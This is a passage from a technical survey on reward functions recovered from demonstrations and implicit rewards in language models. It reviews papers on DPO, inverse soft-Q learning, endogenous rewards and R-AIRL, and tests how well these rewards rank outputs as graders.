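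If one instead computes the token rewards with $\gamma$ below 1 and adds them up without discounting, an extra term of $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} v(s_t)$ remains. This term raises the total reward of responses that pass through states with high values. If training has left those values arbitrary, the extra term is arbitrary too.

A recovered reward can add something to likelihood only if it has a constraint or data that ordinary SFT lacks. Limiting the reward to a few features is one such constraint, because the reward then cannot reproduce every habit that SFT copies. Negative examples provide additional data, and the optimal discriminator measures the expert's probability relative to that of whoever wrote them. The policy's own samples can also help. SFT trains only on expert text, so it doesn't directly constrain the probabilities that follow one of the model's own mistakes. Training on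 samples can constrain the reward there.

### The baseline decides what the expert prefers

The derivation so far assumes a uniform reference policy. With any other reference policy, the expert model $p = p_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)/Z$ rearranges to

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Again, the last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the ranking now depends only on the log-ratio, which measures how much more often the expert gives a response than the reference policy does.

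Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Training raises the ratio for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Afterwards, the log-ratio can score any new response.

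The reference can reverse a ranking. Suppose a question has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Expert probability | Log of expert probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.00 |

Likelihood ranks the answers A, B, C. The log-ratio ranks them B, C, A, putting A, the expert's most common answer, last because the expert gives it less often than the reference does. If the reference changes to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and the expert stays the same, the log-ratios become 0.18, −0.29 and 0. The order is then A, C, B, so B has moved from first to last.

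The demonstrations don't determine which of these is the expert's real preference. If the expert is a language model trained with a penalty for moving away from a known starting model, that starting model is the natural reference. A human expert has no starting model, so we would need to know what they would have written if they hadn't cared which answer they gave, and it is hard to say what that means.

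SFT raises the same problem more sharply, because two derivations of the same loss give different implicit rewards. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive SFT from an imitation objective with a KL penalty towards the base model in place of the usual entropy bonus. They argue that entropy, which averages over the whole vocabulary, could damage what the base model has learned about natural language. Under their assumptions, an SFT model's implicit reward is a log-ratio to the base model, as in DPO. The base model's probabilities are constant during training, so they drop out of the gradient and leave the ordinary SFT loss. A derivation that keeps the entropy bonus leads to the same loss, but its implicit reward is plain log-likelihood. The two rewards can therefore rank outputs differently even though the data, training run and final weights are identical.

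Researchers often choose the baseline by what works in practice. Because plain log-likelihood favours short outputs, *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT and uses the difference as a token-by-token reward for further training. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the resulting model beat the SFT model in 62.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the baseline, the figure was 46.4%. Checkpoints from much earlier or later in SFT worked less well as baselines.

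They interpret this reward as the competence the model gained during the second half of SFT. That is a reasonable description, but it would be odd to conclude that the people or models that produced the demonstrations valued things relative to a half-trained LLaMA. The baseline removes the length bias and leaves a usable signal, which is a good enough reason to train with the reward but weak evidence of what the demonstrators valued.

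### Adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning

Inverse soft-Q learning is an IRL method that learns $Q$ directly and then reads the reward off it. Divyansh Garg and colleagues published it in 2021 under the name IQ-Learn. Li, Vu and colleagues prove that with $\gamma = 1$ and no extra penalty on the reward, its objective is exactly that of SFT. So the method can only depart from SFT through something else in the objective, and Wulfmeier and colleagues make that something explicit. They measure the mismatch between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures with a $\chi^2$ divergence and arrive at a loss to minimise over the expert's tokens:

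$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Big].$$

Here $v$ is in units of $\lambda$. The last term is the SFT loss, which is all that remains when $\lambda = 0$. The squared term is a temporal-difference penalty, so called because it compares values at successive moments. The quantity inside the brackets is the recovered reward of the demonstrated token, divided by $\lambda$. The penalty therefore keeps the rewards small, which constrains the values that SFT leaves undetermined.

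Wulfmeier and colleagues compared this loss with plain SFT and with GAIL on Google's T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing news articles in one sentence (XSUM) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8k). They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8k, summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR) and 285 million English–German sentence pairs (WMT22).

Inverse soft-Q learning improved task performance slightly and output diversity more clearly. In one set of translation runs, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.8 BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. The method also resisted overfitting when trained on small subsets of XSUM. It needs no sampling, and on the smallest T5 model an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL. GAIL was harder to keep stable. Without an added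 likelihood term, its policy often produced outputs of the maximum length on XSUM, as one would expect when each extra token adds a positive reward.

A second version of the method uses the policy's own samples. It applies the penalty to a mixture of expert text and sampled text, while the SFT term still covers only expert text. The researchers took the rewards for their analysis from this online version, with a mixing weight of 0.1 for the samples. They had the model write outputs for the full validation sets, added up the rewards over each output, and computed the rank correlation between these totals and the usual metric for the task. A correlation of 1 means that the two orderings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For comparison, they did the same with rewards from plain SFT:

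| Task | Metric | Inverse soft-Q with samples | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-Lsum | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| WMT22 | ChrF | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| GSM8k | Accuracy with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| GSM8k | Accuracy without calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

ROUGE and ChrF, like BLEU, measure overlap with a reference text. On translation, the correlation also rose with the strength of the penalty. Wulfmeier and colleagues conclude that the method builds task-relevant quality into the reward. They found that the policy's own samples were important for consistent correlations on all the tasks. They suggest that GSM8k had the lowest correlation because only the final number determines accuracy, so most of the tokens in a solution don't affect it.

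These correlations are the paper's main evidence for a discriminative benefit, but they may not measure one. The calculation pools outputs for different prompts. If $\gamma = 1$, an output's total reward is its log-likelihood plus $v(x)$, which differs from prompt to prompt. Inverse soft-Q learning trains these values, while SFT leaves them arbitrary. A model that had learned which Reddit posts are easy to summarise could get a high correlation without being able to tell a good summary of a post from a bad one. The SFT rewards could have a correlation near zero even if the likelihood is useful, because the arbitrary prompt values obscure it. Wulfmeier and colleagues don't report the $\gamma$ they used, and a discount would complicate the relationship between reward and likelihood without removing the problem.

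Ranking several outputs for the same prompt would separate the two explanations. It would also help to see rows for GAIL and for the version without samples, which is used for most of the paper's other results. The 0.64 on TLDR is encouraging, but a reward that scores 0.17 on GSM8k would be a weak grader of mathematics however that result is interpreted.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

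Pairwise accuracy avoids the problem with pooled prompts. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used it in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* to compare DPO's log-ratio with an explicit reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They trained both on the same preference data, starting from Gemma and Mistral models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

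The explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 at worst. The implicit reward also did worse in narrower tests that changed only the prompts or only the source of the responses.

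An implicit reward can score a correct answer highly even when the model is extremely unlikely to write it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, therefore reject the intuitive explanation that implicit rewards perform poorly because producing a solution is often harder than checking one. Raising the score of a correct answer does mean raising its probability, but the score measures that probability relative to the reference model's, so the answer can remain improbable. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, a model whose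 implicit reward ranks the solution above every incorrect answer may still need tens of millions of attempts to write it.

They backed up the proof with an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a one-billion-parameter model identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs by its implicit reward, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When the researchers asked the same model to write a valid route, it never succeeded.

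Their own explanation is that implicit rewards attach to particular tokens. A language model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Write $h$ for the representation of a prompt and response. If training adjusts only the last layer, then one step on a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$ changes the explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ in proportion to

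$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle.$$

A paraphrase of the preferred response has a representation close to the original's, so its reward also goes up, even if the two share no words. For the implicit reward, the corresponding expression has a coefficient for every pair of tokens in the two responses. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same and tends to be negative if they differ but could appear in the same place.

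The start of an answer shows this, because all possible first words share a total probability of 1. Suppose training raises "Yes" and lowers "No". The probability that "Yes" gains has to come from other openings, which may include "Absolutely", and some of the probability that "No" loses may go to "Never". In that case, the model has learned to favour agreement even though "Absolutely" has become less likely and "Never" more likely.

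Razin and colleagues found this effect in a controlled test. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained reward models to prefer agreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was right every time and the implicit one about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, and means the implicit model almost always preferred disagreement in the new wordings.

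The results on ordinary data were less extreme. The researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and separately on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. They then measured accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, on pairs with similar content in different words (a wording shift), and on pairs from another domain:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
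|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Wording shift | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Other domain | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same kind | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Wording shift | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Other domain | 0.505 | 0.517 |

For the chat-trained models, the wording shift consisted of paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. For the mathematics-trained models, it was a second mathematics benchmark, on which the implicit reward's accuracy fell from near-perfect to almost chance. Yet the implicit reward did better when chat-trained models judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open, but the result suggests that implicit rewards are not always worse. They also tested whether the reference policy caused the gap, and the gap remained when they removed the policy.

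Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point to a reason why any learned reward might be sensitive to wording. In the decision process for text, a small edit leads to a different state, probably one that the reward model never saw in training. According to Razin and colleagues, an explicit reward is protected because its hidden representations place many of these unseen states close to familiar ones.

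Both comparisons tested only implicit rewards learned from preference pairs, not from demonstrations alone. Rewards learned from demonstrations seem likely to have the same weakness, because SFT also raises the probability of particular tokens at the expense of their competitors. Demonstrations include no rejected responses, so they give even less indication of which differences matter.

### A reward inside every language model

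Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) go furthest in trusting a model's own probabilities. In *Generalist Reward Models*, they claim that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. They start from the equivalence between next-token prediction and inverse soft-Q learning. The logits solve the IRL problem, so the identity for $r(s,a)$ turns them into what the researchers call the endogenous reward. They also work through the telescoping sum and acknowledge that a response's total reward is its log-likelihood plus a constant for the prompt.

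The mathematics is right, but the conclusion that the reward is a good judge depends on an assumption. Li, Xu and colleagues assume that whoever wrote the training data follows the best policy for the true reward with an entropy bonus, so the better of two responses is the one this expert is more likely to write. This may be tolerable for carefully chosen demonstrations. For text from the web, it implies that a popular misconception deserves a higher reward than a correction few people bother to write. The researchers warn that a model might reward outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful.

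They also prove that the preferences implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$, $H$ is the length of the response and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in log-probability for any token in any state. This difference can never exceed 1, so with $\alpha = 1$ and a response of 500 tokens, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004, and a real model is unlikely to be that accurate for its worst token.

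Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. It rated the better response higher 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% for the same Qwen model when the researchers asked it directly whether a response was good. Most of its advantage came from chat, where it scored 84.7%. It scored 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, and at least two of the trained reward models did better on each.

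On the hard part of the benchmark, where the worse response has the more polished style, the endogenous reward was right 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. Asking the model directly gave 57.8%. The trained reward models also did poorly, at 38% to 56%. The same network was a better judge here when asked directly than when its probability for the text served as the score. Formally, the same theory covers the direct question, because its score is the likelihood of the one-word response "yes" to a prompt that contains the answer. But that likelihood measures how the model judges the answer rather than how likely it is to write it.

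Two details make it harder to credit the result to next-token prediction. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5 had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning, so its probabilities reflect more than imitation. And the RM-Bench scores do not come from the plain sum in the theory. The researchers multiplied each token's reward by a weight that starts at 1, shrinks by 7% per token and levels off at 0.03. In a 300-token response, the first 49 tokens carry about 65% of the total weight. The weighting reduces the bias towards short responses, and it makes the comparison depend mostly on the opening of each answer. It also breaks the telescoping, because the value after one token no longer has the same weight as the value before the next. As a result, the score includes values of intermediate states that next-token prediction does not determine. The researchers used different weights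 for their other preference benchmark and reported no results for the plain sum.

A weighted score built from an instruction-tuned model's logits can compete with some trained reward models on ordinary pairs. This doesn't conflict with the near-zero correlations that Wulfmeier and colleagues found for SFT rewards, because they pooled different prompts and used models without preference training.

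The endogenous reward also changes with the prompt, as any likelihood does. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model system prompts for four fields (academia, business, literature and art, and entertainment) and tested each resulting reward on preference data from all four. Each was most accurate on its own field. With the entertainment prompt, accuracy was 72% on entertainment pairs and 30% on academic pairs. A user can therefore steer the grader by changing the system prompt. The ranking depends on what the prompt says the text is supposed to be, so the model has no single set of preferences to recover.

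*LC-ERD* (2026) builds on the endogenous reward and makes the stronger claim that the recovered reward is unique. The proof selects the smallest reward, by a chosen measure of size, among those consistent with the data. Such a rule usually picks out a single reward, but the uniqueness comes from the rule, because the rewards it discards give the training text the same likelihood as the one it selects.

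## Testing whether the recovered reward can judge outputs

A recovered reward should pass four increasingly difficult tests before it is used as a grader. First, it should separate expert outputs from a policy's outputs on prompts not used in training. Second, it should rank several outputs by one policy for the same prompt. Third, that ranking should agree with a measure of quality not used in training. Fourth, the agreement should hold on other tasks and models. The separation test is the easiest to run, because the experimenter already knows which outputs came from the expert, but it is the least relevant to grading.

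### Why separating sources does not settle the ranking

Suppose a discriminator's score depends only on how the writer formats lists. Expert outputs average 3 and policy outputs average 0, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An expert output then scores higher than a policy output 98% of the time, so the AUC is 0.98. If formatting is unrelated to correctness, the same score ranks a correct policy answer above an incorrect one only half the time.

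A score can also grade answers perfectly while separating the expert from the policy only weakly. If the expert is always right, the policy is right 80% of the time, and both write in exactly the same style, a score that detects every error has a separation AUC of only 0.6, because the expert's answers tie with the 80% of the policy's answers that are correct. Real discriminators fall somewhere between these cases. Those of Wiliński and colleagues had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.91, but using them to pick among 16 responses brought only modest gains.

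*Limitation Learning* (2025) closely examines one discriminator trained on dialogue. The discriminator gave the highest reward to replies consisting of a word and a question mark, and the lowest to replies consisting only of question marks. In both cases the expert had replied with a follow-up question. The discriminator had learned that replies contain words and punctuation, but this does not help in choosing between two complete sentences.

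The ranking also depends on when training stops. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that a discriminator trained on pairs of teacher and student responses has the same ideal score as an ordinary one, up to a constant for each prompt. That score is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to that of the negatives. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse, so the ideal score favours A by log 16, or about 2.8.

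If the student then overshoots as it learns and gives A 90% of the time, the ideal score is 0.8 higher for B, although the teacher has not changed. If training stopped here and the discriminator were kept as a grader, it would score the teacher's less common answer higher.

Ma and colleagues keep responses by earlier students among the negatives. If half the negatives come from students who split evenly between A and B, the score in the overshooting case favours A again, by 0.5. In their experiments with GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh student responses dipped below chance six times without the earlier responses and once with them.

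*Escaping the Verifier* addresses the related problem that a critic shown one answer at a time can only guess its author once the policy writes like the expert. The researchers instead had their critic compare two answers to the same question and either pick one or declare a tie. They then used it to run a knockout tournament among the policy's own answers to mathematics questions from the DeepMath dataset. With 16 answers per question, the tournament raised accuracy from 41.3% for single answers to 53.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 49.1% to 57.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model. The tournaments included no expert answers, and the researchers checked the winners against an answer key, so the critic had learned something about quality as well as authorship.

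### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) preferred the reward from the classifier that distinguishes a model's outputs after fine-tuning from its outputs before. They wanted to use it to pick among the fine-tuned model's responses, so it didn't need to detect how that model differs from GPT-4. Picking the highest-scoring response extrapolates the change that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning made responses more helpful on average, the response that looks most fine-tuned may be even more helpful.

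They had about 25,600 demonstrations for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness, and used publicly available reward models as stand-ins for human judgement. By this measure, best-of-N with their reward matched or beat best-of-N with a reward trained on human preference pairs. They also had GPT-4 compare the selected responses with the alternatives:

| Task | Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
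| Harmlessness | Fine-tuned model, no selection | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness | Selection by preference-trained reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | Fine-tuned model, no selection | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Selection by preference-trained reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

These are large gains over no selection, and the candidates all came from one model, so the reward passed a real ranking test. The measure of quality is less convincing, because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so a response could win by resembling GPT-4. The public reward models avoid this problem, but they rated a fine-tuned GPT-2 as more harmless than GPT-4's own demonstrations. GPT-4 refused to answer some of the test prompts, which may partly explain this odd result.

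### A reward for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in October 2025 by Claudio Fanconi, Nicolás Astorga and Mihaela van der Schaar, tests a single kind of reward on ranking, transfer and error-finding, using tasks with known correct answers. Their method, R-AIRL, counts both expert traces and policy traces that reach the expert's final answer as positives, and adds corrupted expert traces to the negatives.

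For GSM8K, a program corrupted the traces by flipping an arithmetic sign, changing a number slightly or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. The other two benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, which has questions from many fields with up to ten options each, and MedReason, which draws on medical examinations in the United States and India. For these, ChatGPT wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options.

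The critic is a language model with a new output layer that produces one number per token. Given a token and everything before it, the critic estimates the probability $D$ that the trace is a positive example, and the reward is again the log-odds of $D$. The sparse version trains only on the last token of a trace, the interval version on every fifteenth token, and the dense version on every token. In the sparse and interval versions, a token without its own score takes the score of the next token that has one.

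Dense training labels every token in a wrong solution as negative, even if nine of its steps are good and only one is bad. The same opening steps also occur in correct solutions, so the ideal $D$ for an unfinished trace is roughly the share of positives among all traces that start this way. This "step reward" therefore predicts whether the solution will end up correct. It can fall at a mistake, but it can also fall at a valid step that is often followed by mistakes.

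R-AIRL alternates between updating the critic and training the policy. For each question, the policy generates eight solutions, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A solution's score is the mean of its token rewards, and every token gets the same credit, so even the dense version provides no signal about which step to change.

Fanconi and colleagues trained three models on each benchmark. They then sampled 16 answers per question from each trained model and picked the one with the highest reward. In the table, the number before each arrow is the percentage correct for a random pick, and the number after it is the percentage correct for the reward's pick:

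| Benchmark | Model | SFT, one answer | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 → 88.8 | 78.8 → 82.5 | 38.4 → 55.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 → 82.1 | 67.6 → 78.2 | 64.6 → 71.1 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 → 93.0 | 87.8 → 91.2 | 89.6 → 91.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 → 51.5 | 50.6 → 53.1 | 43.8 → 46.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 → 42.3 | 36.6 → 38.1 | 37.9 → 39.7 |
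| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 → 62.1 | 53.5 → 62.2 | 55.1 → 59.2 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 → 70.1 | 66.3 → 67.2 | 66.5 → 66.6 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 → 79.9 | 76.3 → 81.4 | 75.1 → 80.9 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 → 69.9 | 69.1 → 71.4 | 69.2 → 69.9 |

Training with the best version of the reward beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and both exceptions involved Llama. The gains on GSM8K were about 14 to 16 points. The other gains were at most 2.5 points, with 95% intervals of about two points either way, so each is weak evidence on its own.

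### What the selection gains are worth

Picking outputs by reward beat picking at random in 26 of 27 settings. The median gain was 2.5 points. The settings share questions and base models, so they aren't independent, but a useless reward would still be very unlikely to beat random picking this often.

The largest gain, 17.4 points, is less impressive than it looks. Dense training had left Qwen2.5-7B with 38.4% accuracy on GSM8K, far below the 70.1% of its SFT counterpart. Using the reward to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy to 55.7%, still below what the SFT model achieved with a single answer. A grader has a lot of room to help such an unreliable policy because many sets of 16 contain both right and wrong answers. It is also odd to recommend a reward for repairing damage caused by training on it. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the damage to the dense critic's many token-level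 mistakes, which made the policy's reward noisy.

The comparison with other ways of choosing is more informative. It uses GSM8K and MMLU-Pro candidates from the SFT models, which never trained on the reward. With two candidates, the reward beat majority voting in all 18 settings, which is expected because a vote between two different answers is a tie. With 16 candidates, it beat majority voting in only 5 of 18. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, voting added 15.6 points and the best reward added 11.3.

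Weighting the votes by reward did better than plain voting in 15 of the 18 settings, but never by more than 2.2 points. So the reward adds a little information beyond agreement among samples. But majority voting needs short answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for outputs such as cover letters.

The reward also beat picking the likeliest answer in 16 of the 18 settings, so it adds something to likelihood.

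To test transfer, Fanconi and colleagues used interval rewards trained with Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on each of the three benchmarks to rank answers from the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B. All 18 pairings of reward and target task showed a gain, from 1.9 to 13.0 points. For instance, the reward trained with Llama on GSM8K added 4.9 points on MMLU-Pro.

Some of these figures need checking. For both models, the reward trained on medical questions gives exactly the same gain on GSM8K as the reward trained on GSM8K, and the same gain on MMLU-Pro as the reward trained on MMLU-Pro. These four matches suggest a copying error, and they include the highest cross-task gains, 12.1 and 13.0 points. The remaining cross-task gains are all positive, so the reward seems to transfer between subjects. All three benchmarks test reasoning that ends in a short, checkable answer, so the results don't show whether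 the reward can judge essays or advice.

### How much comes from the labels

Fanconi and colleagues call their supervision verifier-free because it checks the policy's answer against the expert's, not a separate answer key. On these benchmarks, the expert's answer is normally correct, so it serves as an answer key, and the critic learns from labels that closely track correctness. Training the same models directly on correct answers did better than the best R-AIRL version in all nine combinations, by roughly one to five points. But the learned reward can score a new answer when no key exists.

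An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K separates the contributions. It starts from a critic without answer agreement, which falls back on the usual contrast between expert and policy, and then adds agreement and each type of corruption in turn. The AUC here compares correct answers with incorrect ones:

| Training labels | Policy accuracy | Best-of-16 gain | AUC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
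| No answer agreement | 31% | 4 points | 0.62 |
| Answer agreement | 56% | 8 points | 0.77 |
| + altered numbers | 58% | 10 points | 0.78 |
| + swapped numbers | 56% | 15 points | 0.84 |
| + altered operators | 56% | 18 points | 0.85 |

Without agreement, the reward tells right from wrong only slightly better than chance. Adding agreement changes both the critic and the policy, so the rise from 4 to 8 points can't be attributed to the critic alone. The last four rows allow a cleaner comparison because their policies are about equally accurate, and the gain still more than doubles. The reward's correlation with correctness also rose from 0.18 without agreement to 0.54 with all the corruptions, while its correlation with formatting fell from a high of 0.28 to 0.11.

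The most direct evidence on this question comes from only one small model on one benchmark. Knowing which text came from the expert gave a weak signal of quality. Most of the grading ability came from examples that paired the expert's style with wrong reasoning and the policy's style with right answers.

A high AUC for correctness also doesn't guarantee that a reward can judge outputs. Llama's sparse reward on MMLU-Pro has an AUC of 0.69, yet it was the only reward whose picks were worse than random. The AUC appears to pool all questions, as Wulfmeier and colleagues' correlations did, so it may partly reflect which questions are easy.

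### Finding the faulty step

A reward for each token might also locate an error. To test this, Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and changed one operator or number in the reasoning, leaving the final answer unchanged. They looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next and counted a hit if the drop was close enough to the change.

The best result is 86.1%, for Llama's interval reward within seven tokens. An interval reward can only change every 15 tokens, which makes a hit easy, and the result is 30.1 points above the 56.0% expected by chance. Llama's dense reward scored lower, but its result is more impressive because it found the change to within one token 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

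The test uses the same kinds of changes that the critic saw during training, where a program flipped signs and altered numbers. The result shows that the critic can find planted arithmetic errors in new solutions. For mistakes that models make on their own, the evidence is limited to selected examples. In one, the reward drops at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic there is correct, so the error must be in how the solution applies it to the question. If so, the critic caught something subtler than a wrong sign, but measuring how often it does so would require many labelled natural errors.

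### Step-level rewards with an outcome check

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also learns a reward for every token from expert traces. The expert traces come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with four for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems. The method follows the maximum-entropy gradient and uses importance sampling to estimate the average in it that is hard to compute. It weights each trace from the policy in training by $\exp(r)/\pi$, where $r$ is the trace's total reward and $\pi$ is its probability under that policy.

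These weights can be very uneven. If two traces have equal reward but log-probabilities of −100 and −120, the less likely one gets about 500 million times the weight of the other. Unless the learned rewards offset such differences, one unusual trace will dominate each batch.

In the main experiments, the policy also received a reward for correct final answers. With that outcome reward at a weight of 1, the learned reward had a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1. The natural comparison is the same training with the outcome reward alone:

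| Model | Test | Outcome reward only | With learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics, one fixed answer | 31.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics, average of 16 samples | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Coding, one fixed answer | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, one fixed answer | 38.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, average of 16 samples | 37.3% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Coding, one fixed answer | 35.5% | 39.8% |

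On mathematics, most of the smaller model's advantage with fixed answers comes from AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest where it solved three problems instead of one. The advantage shrinks to about one point for both models when the score is averaged over 16 samples. The coding gains are larger but have no corresponding check.

Wu and colleagues used the reward as a grader by sampling answers to each AIME 2024 problem from the Qwen3-4B base model and picking the one with the highest mean token reward. This beat majority voting at every sample size they tried. R-AIRL did less well against majority voting, but it was tested on far more questions. Wu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the learned reward alone. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose 13.6 points above the starting model's, so the reward probably contains information about correctness.

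The information again comes partly from the correctness labels. The method treats the policy's correct solutions as additional expert traces and only its failed solutions as negatives. When the researchers stopped counting correct solutions as expert traces, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 33.5% to 31.7%, the same as with the outcome reward alone. In that experiment, the contrast between Claude's traces and the policy's produced no measurable improvement in average accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the steps with low rewards are the ones that contain mistakes.

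### Deciding whether to use a reward as a grader

The following procedure would catch most of the problems above.

1. Sample about 16 outputs per prompt from the model whose work the reward will grade, on prompts that neither the model nor the reward has trained on.
2. Get quality labels from an answer key, a test suite or people who can't see the scores. The model that wrote the demonstrations should not be the judge, and neither should a model whose ratings are among the reward's features.
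3. For each prompt, count how often the reward ranks a better output above a worse one, and average over prompts. A pooled AUC is no substitute.
4. Compare the best-of-N gain with the largest gain possible. If a random pick is right 50% of the time and 80% of the sets contain a correct answer, a reward that reaches 56% has captured a fifth of what was available.
5. Try cheaper graders on the same outputs, such as length, likelihood, majority voting where it applies, and asking a language model directly. Include random scores as a control. In *TAD* (2026), a study of robot control, a policy trained on random noise reached 42% success at one point during sampling, while the policies trained on learned rewards ended near 26%.
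6. Repeat the test for every new task, model or version of the reward.

A reward that clearly beats simpler graders may be good enough to rank outputs of the kind tested. Accepting or rejecting single outputs also requires the score's absolute value to be reliable, because that value is compared with a threshold. The scores from R-AIRL's critics often aren't reliable in this way. When they are read as probabilities of correctness, their average error ranges from 2 to 51 percentage points.

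A separation AUC close to 1 together with near-random rankings within a prompt suggests that a reward is detecting style or source. So does a classifier that uses only length, punctuation and formatting but separates the sources almost as well as the full reward. Rewriting answers can help confirm this. The reward is a poor grader, however well it separates the sources, if putting a wrong answer into the expert's style raises the answer's score more than correcting it does, or if an expert answer with a planted error scores higher than a correct answer from the policy.

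## Training a model on the recovered reward

Most people who recover a reward from demonstrations want to train a policy on it, but doing so works against using it to judge outputs. Training on a discriminator's score succeeds when the policy's outputs become hard to tell from the expert's. If the two matched exactly, the best discriminator would output one half for every response. The expert in the earlier example gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. If a policy does the reverse, the best discriminator's log-odds are about 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B. Once the policy has learned the expert's proportions, both are zero, even though the expert still favours A.

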